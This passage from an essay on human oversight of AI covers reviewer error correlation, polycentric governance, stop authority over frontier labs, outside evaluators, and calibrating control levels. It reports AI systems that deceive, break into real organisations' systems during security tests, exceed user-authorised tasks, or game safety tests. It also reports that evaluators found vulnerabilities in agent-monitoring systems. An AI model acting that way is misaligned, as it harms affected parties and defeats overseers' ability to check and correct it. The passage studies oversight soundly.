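The recital also makes the rule fairly easy to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate verifications can be enough. A second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

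### What a second reviewer is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each of two reviewers misses an error with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, the reviewers' misses are independent of each other; if *r* is 1, they always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss an error, and the second is the increase due to correlation between their misses. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, two independent reviewers both miss 9% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 19.5%. With a correlation of 1, they both miss 30%, so the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

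Letting either of two reviewers block a decision also increases the share of correct decisions that are blocked. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of correct decisions, and their errors are independent, both approve a correct decision 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The other 19% are wrongly blocked, nearly twice as many as with one reviewer.

In the benefits office, a reviewer can block the decision to stop a payment. As before, 600 of the 1,000 flags are wrong. Suppose for now that the city pays for enough hours for every reviewer to examine every flagged claim, with the error rates above.

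| Arrangement | Honest claimants who lose payments (of 600) | Fraudulent claims that keep being paid (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 180 | 40 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can block | 54 | 76 |
| Two reviewers with correlation 0.5, either can block | 117 | 58 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must agree to block | 306 | 4 |
| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 130 | 11 |

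The voting rule matters as much as the number of reviewers. If either reviewer can keep a claimant's payments going, adding a second reviewer protects more honest people, at some cost to the treasury. Requiring both to agree before payments continue would leave more honest people without money than having a single reviewer. Article 14(5) follows the more protective rule, since nobody may act on a match until both people have confirmed it.

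Three independent reviewers deciding by majority vote make both kinds of mistake less often than one reviewer does. Laux similarly remarks that two people are almost always too few to gain much by pooling judgments, and that legislators should have added a third person if they wanted better judgment from Article 14(5). Requiring two people is more useful as a guard against bad motives, because someone who wants to misuse a match needs an accomplice.

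This depends on keeping the correlation between the reviewers' errors low. Two officials who read the same summary, see the same score and report to the same manager will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second can see the first one's verdict, they may copy it. The office could hide the score and the first verdict, and send some files to reviewers in another city. It could measure the correlation by mixing in old claims whose true outcomes it knows and counting how often both reviewers get the same ones wrong.

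When an office is short of time, having a second official review the same claims may also be the wrong choice. In the real caseload, one official has time to check only 192 of the 1,000 claims properly but catches every wrong flag among them. If the city hires a second official and both go through all 1,000 claims, picking at random which to check properly, some of their choices will overlap. Together they will properly check about 347 different claims and find 208 wrong flags. If they divide the claims between them instead, they can properly check about 538 and find 323 wrong flags.

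### Many centres of authority

The city may appoint the official, the manager and the auditor, so dividing work among them within the office has limited effect. A company's owners may likewise choose both its managers and the board that supervises them. The division is more robust if some of the power belongs to people the city cannot appoint or dismiss.

Polycentric governance is governance by several partly independent centres of authority that check one another. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the term in 1961 for American metropolitan areas, where reformers wanted to merge the many overlapping local governments and agencies. His wife, Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, developed the idea by studying shared resources such as water and fisheries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recounts how her work showed governments, private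 actors, civil society and international bodies governing through many interactions, without a single point of control.

Monocentric governance is the opposite of polycentric governance. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026), which applies the distinction to activities on the Moon, describes monocentric governance as carried out only by governments, in clearly separated territories. Polycentric governance also includes private and public-private bodies, works at several scales, and often involves overlapping jurisdictions.

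This overlap is easy to lose when people apply the idea to AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes that developers handle training, safety tests and documentation, that deployers handle local monitoring and human oversight, and that regulators and courts handle standards, liability and enforcement. The public contributes criticism and democratic pressure. This division is sensible, but if only one party has the power to do each job, nobody else can step in when that party fails. For the centres to check one another, at least two of them must be able to act on the same problem. In the benefits office, for instance, a data protection authority and a court might both be able to suspend the fraud system, and the council might be able to cut off its funding.

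One argument for polycentric governance is that it gives people with local knowledge a say. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how ambitious state schemes failed when planners suppressed local people's practical knowledge. Staff at a women's refuge could immediately explain why house moves are poor evidence of fraud, while the provider's engineers and the city treasurer might take years to find out. If the refuge had a formal right to challenge the system, the city might learn about the problem sooner.

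A second argument is that several centres can try different rules and learn from the results. One city might require written reasons for every stopped payment while another hides the score from its reviewers, and they could compare how many honest claimants lost money. Elinor Ostrom similarly argued in 2010 that smaller climate initiatives can start to have effects at their own scale without waiting for a global agreement.

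Differences between fisheries and fraud systems weaken the analogy, however. People who fish the same waters can often see one another's boats and notice when the catch falls. Claimants cannot see the scores, usually do not know one another and may never learn that a machine flagged them. AI governance cannot rely on users to notice problems, so it needs disclosure rules that supply the missing information.

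### The Four Societal Actors framework

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply polycentric ideas to society as a whole. They count some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside People, the State and Enterprises, because other actors have to arrange their behaviour around these systems, can't easily bypass them and treat their outputs as decisions. They compare these systems to corporations, which people came to treat as actors for practical reasons, and don't claim that AI is conscious or a legal person.

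Each of the four can hold five kinds of power.

| Kind of power | What it consists of | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Providing or withholding resources | The city stops a payment |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and information systems | The score determines which claims look suspicious |
| Narrative | Shaping opinion and behaviour through communication | The city's press office describes flagged claimants as cheats |
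| Authoritative | Giving orders that others accept as legitimate | The official's signature makes the decision binding |
| Physical | Using force or restricting movement | Bailiffs evict a claimant who can no longer pay rent |

According to the framework, AI's power is at present mainly epistemic and narrative, but epistemic power feeds the other kinds. In the benefits office, the score has no legal force, yet it leads to the signature, the stopped payment and perhaps the eviction. The framework cites a real case from the UK, where the Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm that flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud.

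For a remedy they turn to the American founders. Thomas Jefferson wanted power spread widely, Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong centre, and James Madison led the design of a constitution that used each to restrain the other. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a similar mixture for AI. Their distributed checks include:

- impact assessments that let a community refuse an AI system;
- competition between open-source, public and private AI;
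- compulsory human override where the stakes are high;
- expiry dates on an AI system's authority to decide, so that it lapses unless someone renews it.

The central checks are meant to prevent large failures that local bodies could not handle:

- a legal duty on deployers to act in the interest of the people affected;
- independent oversight bodies that can compel organisations to hand over evidence;
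- a ban on AI decisions in some areas, such as criminal sentencing and asylum;
- public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on private companies.

Under this scheme, the council's permission for the fraud system might lapse after two years. To decide on renewal, the council would need to know how often the system's flags are wrong, and a provider might refuse to tell a single city. A national oversight body could compel the provider to disclose the figure, and the council could then decide whether to veto renewal. Without the national body's help, the council would have to trust the provider. The veto would stay with the council because a national body might care less about one city's claimants.

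The most disputable part of the proposal is counting AI as an actor. This draws attention to influence that no official deliberately chose, as when an office rebuilds its procedures around a score until it can hardly work without one. But it also makes responsibility harder to trace, because officials can say that "the system" stopped a woman's payments when people chose the threshold, the workload and the software. The framework leaves the design of accountability to later work. Its eight checks do not depend on the fourth actor, however, since an expiry date or a power to compel evidence binds the city and the provider whether or not the software counts as an actor.

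The framework is also untested, and it assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. To avoid what it calls "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall, it keeps the central bodies small and powerful and lets the local ones act quickly. A city with eight checks and no deadlines for them could easily end up with committees but no decisions.

### The case for a central authority

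Critics of divided authority say it leaves nobody in particular responsible for problems. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines this dispute at the international level, using the history of treaties on trade, the environment and weapons. It defines fragmentation as a patchwork of bodies that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules, and centralisation as putting the issue under one umbrella body. Most real arrangements lie between the two.

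Separate bodies can leave gaps and work against one another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals that damage it. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol was promoting what climate treaties were trying to reduce, and no body had the authority to settle the conflict. Governments took almost three decades to agree to amend the protocol. In AI, Cihon and colleagues found that international law did not clearly cover cyberwarfare using AI when they wrote.

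Powerful actors can also go forum shopping, choosing the body most likely to give them what they want. When developing countries raised intellectual property in one United Nations forum, richer countries moved the issue to a second body and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite the developing countries' protests. The United States led most of the successful moves of this kind. AI companies can do something similar. Leading firms sent representatives to the expert group of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, but seemed to give United Nations meetings lower priority. Large companies can also afford to attend meetings across many forums, while small charities often cannot.

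A central body can avoid some of this. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties steered clear of trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. This shows how effective a central body can be and why people might fear one with the wrong priorities.

Supporters of divided authority and supporters of a central body each accuse the other's design of causing deadlock. Where many bodies must consent, any of them can hold up the rest. But large central bodies are slow too. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak rules that many will. The countries that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept strict rules.

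Forum shopping can even break a deadlock. Campaigners who gave up on one set of weapons talks moved to a separate process, which produced the treaty banning landmines. When talks on autonomous weapons slowed, activists threatened to make the same move. The option to leave helps reformers as well as those who want to escape regulation, though powerful states have used it more successfully.

Regulatory capture is a danger whether authority is centralised or divided. Lobbyists need to win over only one body if a single regulator holds all the authority. Having many regulators makes this harder, but the richest lobbyists can send someone to each. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another,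 co-operate and fill gaps unprompted. Trade bodies did eventually organise themselves into the WTO, but it took decades, which is a long time to wait when AI is changing so fast.

The calculation for the two reviewers also applies to regulators. Suppose two regulators each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault in the fraud system, and their mistakes are independent. If either can suspend the system, it keeps running with the fault 9% of the time. If both must agree to suspend it, that rises to 51%, because one regulator's mistake is enough to prevent suspension. If both rely on the provider's own test report, they will miss the same faults, so the second regulator adds little under either rule. Independent access to evidence may therefore matter more than the number of regulators. It is also harder to secure in AI than in most fields, because few organisations have the computing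 power and expertise to test the most capable systems.

The EU is already centralising some enforcement of its AI Act. The Act relies heavily on national authorities, but the European Commission found in its consultations that delays in naming them, and in naming the bodies that assess whether systems comply, were among the problems that put the Act's application at risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Some centralisation was a reasonable response, because national authorities cannot act as a check until they exist.

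When authority is fragmented, the worst result for the claimant is being sent from the city to the provider, then to one regulator and then to another. Merging them all into one body would prevent this, but it would leave no one else to act if that body failed her. It would be better to let several bodies suspend the system and require one of them to receive every complaint, obtain the evidence and reply by a fixed date. If that body does nothing, the claimant can still go to the others.

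## Who can stop a company that builds frontier AI?

A city can suspend its own fraud-detection system, but it can do little about the company that trained the underlying model. Only a few companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They largely decide for themselves when to train, release or withhold a model. Outsiders can object, but few have stop authority, which is the power to halt an AI system, its training or its release, rather than just advise a halt.

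In September 2026 the heads of the largest frontier companies said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues published their proposal the following month. They argue that companies can build AI and outside evaluators can check it to some extent, but that neither ability is connected to an authority to stop development. Their proposal is about who controls the speed of development and doesn't call for a slowdown.

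### Three questions and four requirements

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for a yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens once AI builds AI faster than people can check the result?

A company could easily respond with a statement of support that commits it to nothing, so the proposal sets four requirements for an answer. It must name a decision owner, the person who took a decision and must explain it afterwards, not just a committee or a job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect. It must include a number that someone else can measure. And it must describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or admit that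 neither has happened.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet with words alone. The mayor might have the power to switch off the benefits office's fraud system, but nobody would know whether the mayor could use that power in practice until the office had worked without the software for a week.

It is harder to choose what to count. Many stops may mean that the supervisors are vigilant, or that the staff whose work they check are careless. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was needed. A company could inflate that count by logging trivial changes, so someone outside the company would have to read a sample of the logged changes.

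### A record, a supervisor and two clocks

The proposal's first measure is a decision record, which the company writes before it acts. The company notes who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later it adds what happened. The record covers releases and also earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, because these can make a release all but inevitable.

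The person who challenges a decision must be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going ahead. The public sees a summary that names the person responsible for the decision. The evidence and the challengers' names stay with an outside supervisor so that junior staff can object safely. A company or a defence ministry may keep the contents of a record secret, but it must disclose that the record exists.

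If something goes badly wrong, a public review examines whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. It does not judge the decision by its outcome, because that would encourage people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The owner must also be senior enough to have real authority over the decision. Otherwise, the record would create another moral crumple zone, with a junior employee named as the owner of a decision that executives had already made.

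The second measure is a supervisor. A team works inside the company with the same access as an employee, but the company neither pays it directly nor chooses its members. All participating companies contribute to a common fund, which an independent body administers. When the team has a concern, it follows an escalation ladder with a deadline at each step:

- a named senior person in the company;
- the company's board;
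- the independent body.

The supervisor's strongest power is to halt activities on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the list cover training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person who holds this power does not report to the chief executive, and the company cannot dismiss them. This arrangement follows bank supervision, in which supervisors send many letters for every licence they withdraw. Banks take the letters seriously because they believe stronger action could follow.

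A supervisor can also make mistakes, so the later contract would need rules for the supervisor's conduct. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The company would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, because the power to stop a company offers no protection if the supervisor is afraid to use it.

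The third measure is two published times for each new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what nobody should trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

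Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation of its AI and starts the next one immediately, while an outside team needs six months to check each one. The first generation is ready in month 4, and its review ends in month 10. The second is ready in month 8, so the company could release it two months before the first review ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that a company carries forward in this way "review debt".

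Under the proposal, each company would publish in advance a rule for what it must complete before its next major step. The proposal does not require checking to be faster than building. In the example, a rule against releasing a generation before the previous one has been reviewed would delay the second generation by two months. A rule against training it before that review would push its release from month 8 to month 14, and later generations would arrive every ten months instead of every four. The choice of rule therefore matters far more than how long building and checking take. A company that set its own rule would have a strong incentive to choose the weaker one.

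### Why the proposal begins with publication

A company needs no one's agreement to publish its decision records, its two times, its rule and a map of who holds each power. Doing so would cost money and invite scrutiny, but rivals would learn about the company's governance, not how to build its models.

Giving an outsider the power to stop a company's work would bind the first company to accept it while its competitors carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave this power to a later contract, which would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, as many treaties do. Even then, a company ordered to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Lasting oversight therefore needs a law with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. The contract would give supervisors experience while legislators wrote that law.

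The evidence for starting small is historical. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the flight recorder, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they chose well-known mechanisms, which are the ones that lasted, so we can't tell how many single rules failed. They acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not show that the measures would work. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

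Publication alone would not stop a company. The paper predicts that every company will express support and that many will publish fluent answers that nobody can check. The independent body that would judge the answers does not exist. Until it does, journalists, investors and customers would have to apply the four requirements themselves, and the only penalty for a bad answer would be embarrassment.

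### What Anthropic's trust and founders control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to describe who controls it when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune explained the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

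The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended. The founders' control ends once there have been fewer than three of them in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the vote.

This arrangement could make it easier for Anthropic to stop itself. Trustees who own no stock do not lose money directly when a delay lowers the share price, and investors who want faster releases cannot outvote the founders, though neither can investors who want slower ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that pension funds and other large owners will use their votes to demand answers from AI companies. At Anthropic, those owners could ask questions or refuse to buy shares, but their votes would rarely decide anything.

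The trust's control is also indirect. It can choose directors, but they would still have to order the executives to halt a training run. That might work for a danger that builds up over a year, but probably not for one that appears suddenly. To meet the four requirements, Anthropic would have to say which person can halt a run and whether anyone has ever tested that power.

A company can also abandon promises it has made only to itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One complaint is that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility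 may well be sensible when the science is changing quickly, but it makes a company's own rules a weak substitute for an outsider with the power to stop the company.

### What an outside evaluator can see

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and tell the public what they conclude.

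METR sent six people to Anthropic, which gave them equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR has much of the access that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for a supervisor, but no power to stop anything.

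| | METR at Anthropic | The proposed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | The same as an employee's |
| **Money** | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | A common fund that an independent body administers |
| **Publication** | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public summaries; the supervisor reports what the company withholds |
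| **Disagreement** | METR can publish it | The supervisor takes it up a ladder with deadlines |
| **Stop authority** | None | A published list of training runs, releases and agent uses |

Several of METR's reviews show what an evaluator can do without that authority. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence about the model supported that conclusion.

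In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the company's models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

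Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. But the review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, under terms that predated the October agreement and let Anthropic block publication. To its credit, Anthropic did not block or redact anything, but readers had to rely on its restraint.

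The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had better access. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. This is close to Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule that a company may hide the content of a record but not its existence. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's interpretation.

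METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came from the same investigation. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. METR could publish that disagreement, but a supervisor could have taken it to the board and demanded a reply by a fixed date.

Outside evaluators can also find faults directly. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations'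 systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR then noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges wrote a month before the October agreement, which at least removed the veto, and METR's reviews are harsher than one would expect from a captured evaluator. But his objection about authority still stands, because candour and access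 don't give an evaluator the power to halt anything.

More authority might not help supervisors much while the evidence about risk is so poor. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies seldom make safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test because its training taught it to game such tests. With such evidence, a supervisor would find it hard to justify stopping a project worth billions, and the company would find it just as hard to show that the project was safe. Much therefore depends on which of them has to prove its case. METR's October review suggests that a company required to rule out misalignment with confidence could not currently do so.

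### Stops that companies and governments have used

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users authorised.

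This is better evidence than any policy document, because the company gave up a planned product for a stated reason. It meets the requirement that someone has used the power to stop. A full answer would also identify the person who made the decision, who may not be the one who explained it, and say whether anyone outside OpenAI could have forced the same result if the company's leaders had disagreed with their own testers.

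The stop was also narrow. By 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), OpenAI had released a later model in the same series. A company that shelves a release can also keep using the model for its own research, and METR argued as early as January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public has access to them. A stop on training would go further. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, but again each company chose to do so.

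On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order issued in June disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

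The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a frontier company within its borders, even after the company has released a model and without a law written for the purpose. But such a stop also affects customers. A benefits office whose software ran on one of the two models would have needed a backup for 19 days. A provider that wants to sell to public bodies should be able to tell them what happens to their work if someone stops the model.

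### Protecting the person who says no

Supervisors and regulators depend on employees who notice problems and are willing to report them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

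The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies may legitimately protect secrets, and an employee who carelessly passes them on has done something wrong even if the motive was safety. But a company that wanted to punish a critic would also cite its information policy. Other employees have to guess which happened, and some may decide it is safer to say nothing to an evaluator.

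Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection they want to the cord above a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Conversations with evaluators would need a more specific protection, and companies could provide it by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may tell an evaluator and through which channel. The agreement would protect only employees who followed it. If a company then dismissed someone who had recently raised a concern, the supervisor could compare the dismissal with the confidential record of challenges. OpenAI's own investigation may have been fair, but people who suspect a company cannot be reassured by an investigation it ran itself.

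### Amodei's proposals for law

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to go beyond voluntary measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

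These proposals overlap with the measures that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, but Amodei would begin with the law. The power to block training is a stop authority, and the waiting period addresses the gap between building and checking in a different way. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on completing a review, because anyone can check whether 90 days have passed. But in the earlier example, where a review takes six months, the wait would end when the review was only half finished.

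David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was charging that a leading company wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Some of the concern is reasonable. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour oversight, concede that it has fixed costs that the largest companies can bear most easily, and they say that the companies under scrutiny must not write the rules. Altman at OpenAI, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Their support suggests that the idea does not favour Anthropic alone, but it does not answer the objection, because all four men lead established companies.

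A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin objected that it also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed to decisions that had cost it money, including its support for SB 53, a California safety law, and its strict safeguards against biological weapons.

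Whether the November plan amounts to capture depends on details that a list of principles cannot settle. A captured regulator would be unlikely to want a law that let an official block Anthropic's next training run on reasonable suspicion. But the company would benefit greatly if the law required near-certain proof of catastrophe and cancelled stricter state laws in exchange. The threshold for coverage also matters, because a small developer far from the frontier might be unaffected, while a company about to catch up would have to pay for compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

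*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation could become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House may resist. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's call for regulation outside Anthropic.

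Whatever Anthropic's motives, there is also reason for caution because a government can use a stop power badly, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, companies cannot know what would lead to another withdrawal, and the public cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

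There is a real risk that a decision to stop a company will be political. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither designation stopped Anthropic from training models, but the dispute shows how a government might use the power to stop training against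 a company that had annoyed it.

Dividing the power to order a stop would reduce this danger. A technical body could decide whether the evidence justified a stop, and a separate official could decide whether to order one. But if both had to agree, a mistake by either could prevent a necessary stop. A better rule might let either one impose a stop for a few days, with published reasons, and require both to agree before extending it. The company could appeal to a court in the meantime. A politically motivated official could then cause only a short delay without the technical body's agreement.

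## How much human control does each setting need?

The power to halt a training run is meant for very large dangers, while correcting a misspelt street name in a claimant's file requires nothing like it. Most decisions that involve AI fall between these extremes, and a single rule for all of them would be too weak for some and wasteful for others.

If the city required a proper 30-minute check of all 10,000 monthly claims, the work would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 33 officials, who would spend most of their time confirming payments that nobody disputes. If it required only that a human approve each decision, the official could satisfy the rule by signing after four minutes, even when a family was about to lose its income.

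### What should set the level

The right level of control depends on how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly someone must decide, how uncertain the machine's answer is, and how good the overseer is at spotting mistakes. A rough calculation shows how these combine. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, and *H* the harm it does before anyone can put it right. The overseer catches a share *c* of the wrong decisions but also overturns a share *d* of the right ones, at a cost of *L* each time. Reviewing a case costs *K* in working time and delay. The average gain from reviewing a case is then

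*pcH* − (1 − *p*)*dL* − *K*

Severity and irreversibility increase *H*, and urgency increases *K*. Uncertainty is *p*, while *c* and *d* measure the overseer's competence.

Some invented figures show how much the answer can vary. Suppose a review costs €15 and the official catches 70% of the software's mistakes. If the software gets 1% of address corrections wrong and each mistake does €20 of harm, reviewing a correction prevents 14 cents of harm on average. If 60% of its proposals to stop a payment are wrong and each wrong stop does €1,000 of harm, reviewing a proposal prevents €420 of harm on average. If the official also lets 10% of real frauds through, at €1,000 each, that costs €40 per review, so the net gain after paying for the review is €365.

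The reviewer's competence matters as much as the stakes. An exhausted official who caught only 5% of the wrong stops would prevent €30 of harm per case but cost €40 in missed fraud. The office would do better with no review than with this official, and better still with a competent one.

The formula doesn't account for a claimant who may have a right to a human decision whatever it costs, or for a faulty software update that can produce a thousand small mistakes at once. Urgency can also rule out review where the harm is worst. The C-RAM gun, for example, allows people half a second to overrule it, so they must exercise most of their control before it is switched on.

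### Boundaries and if-then rules

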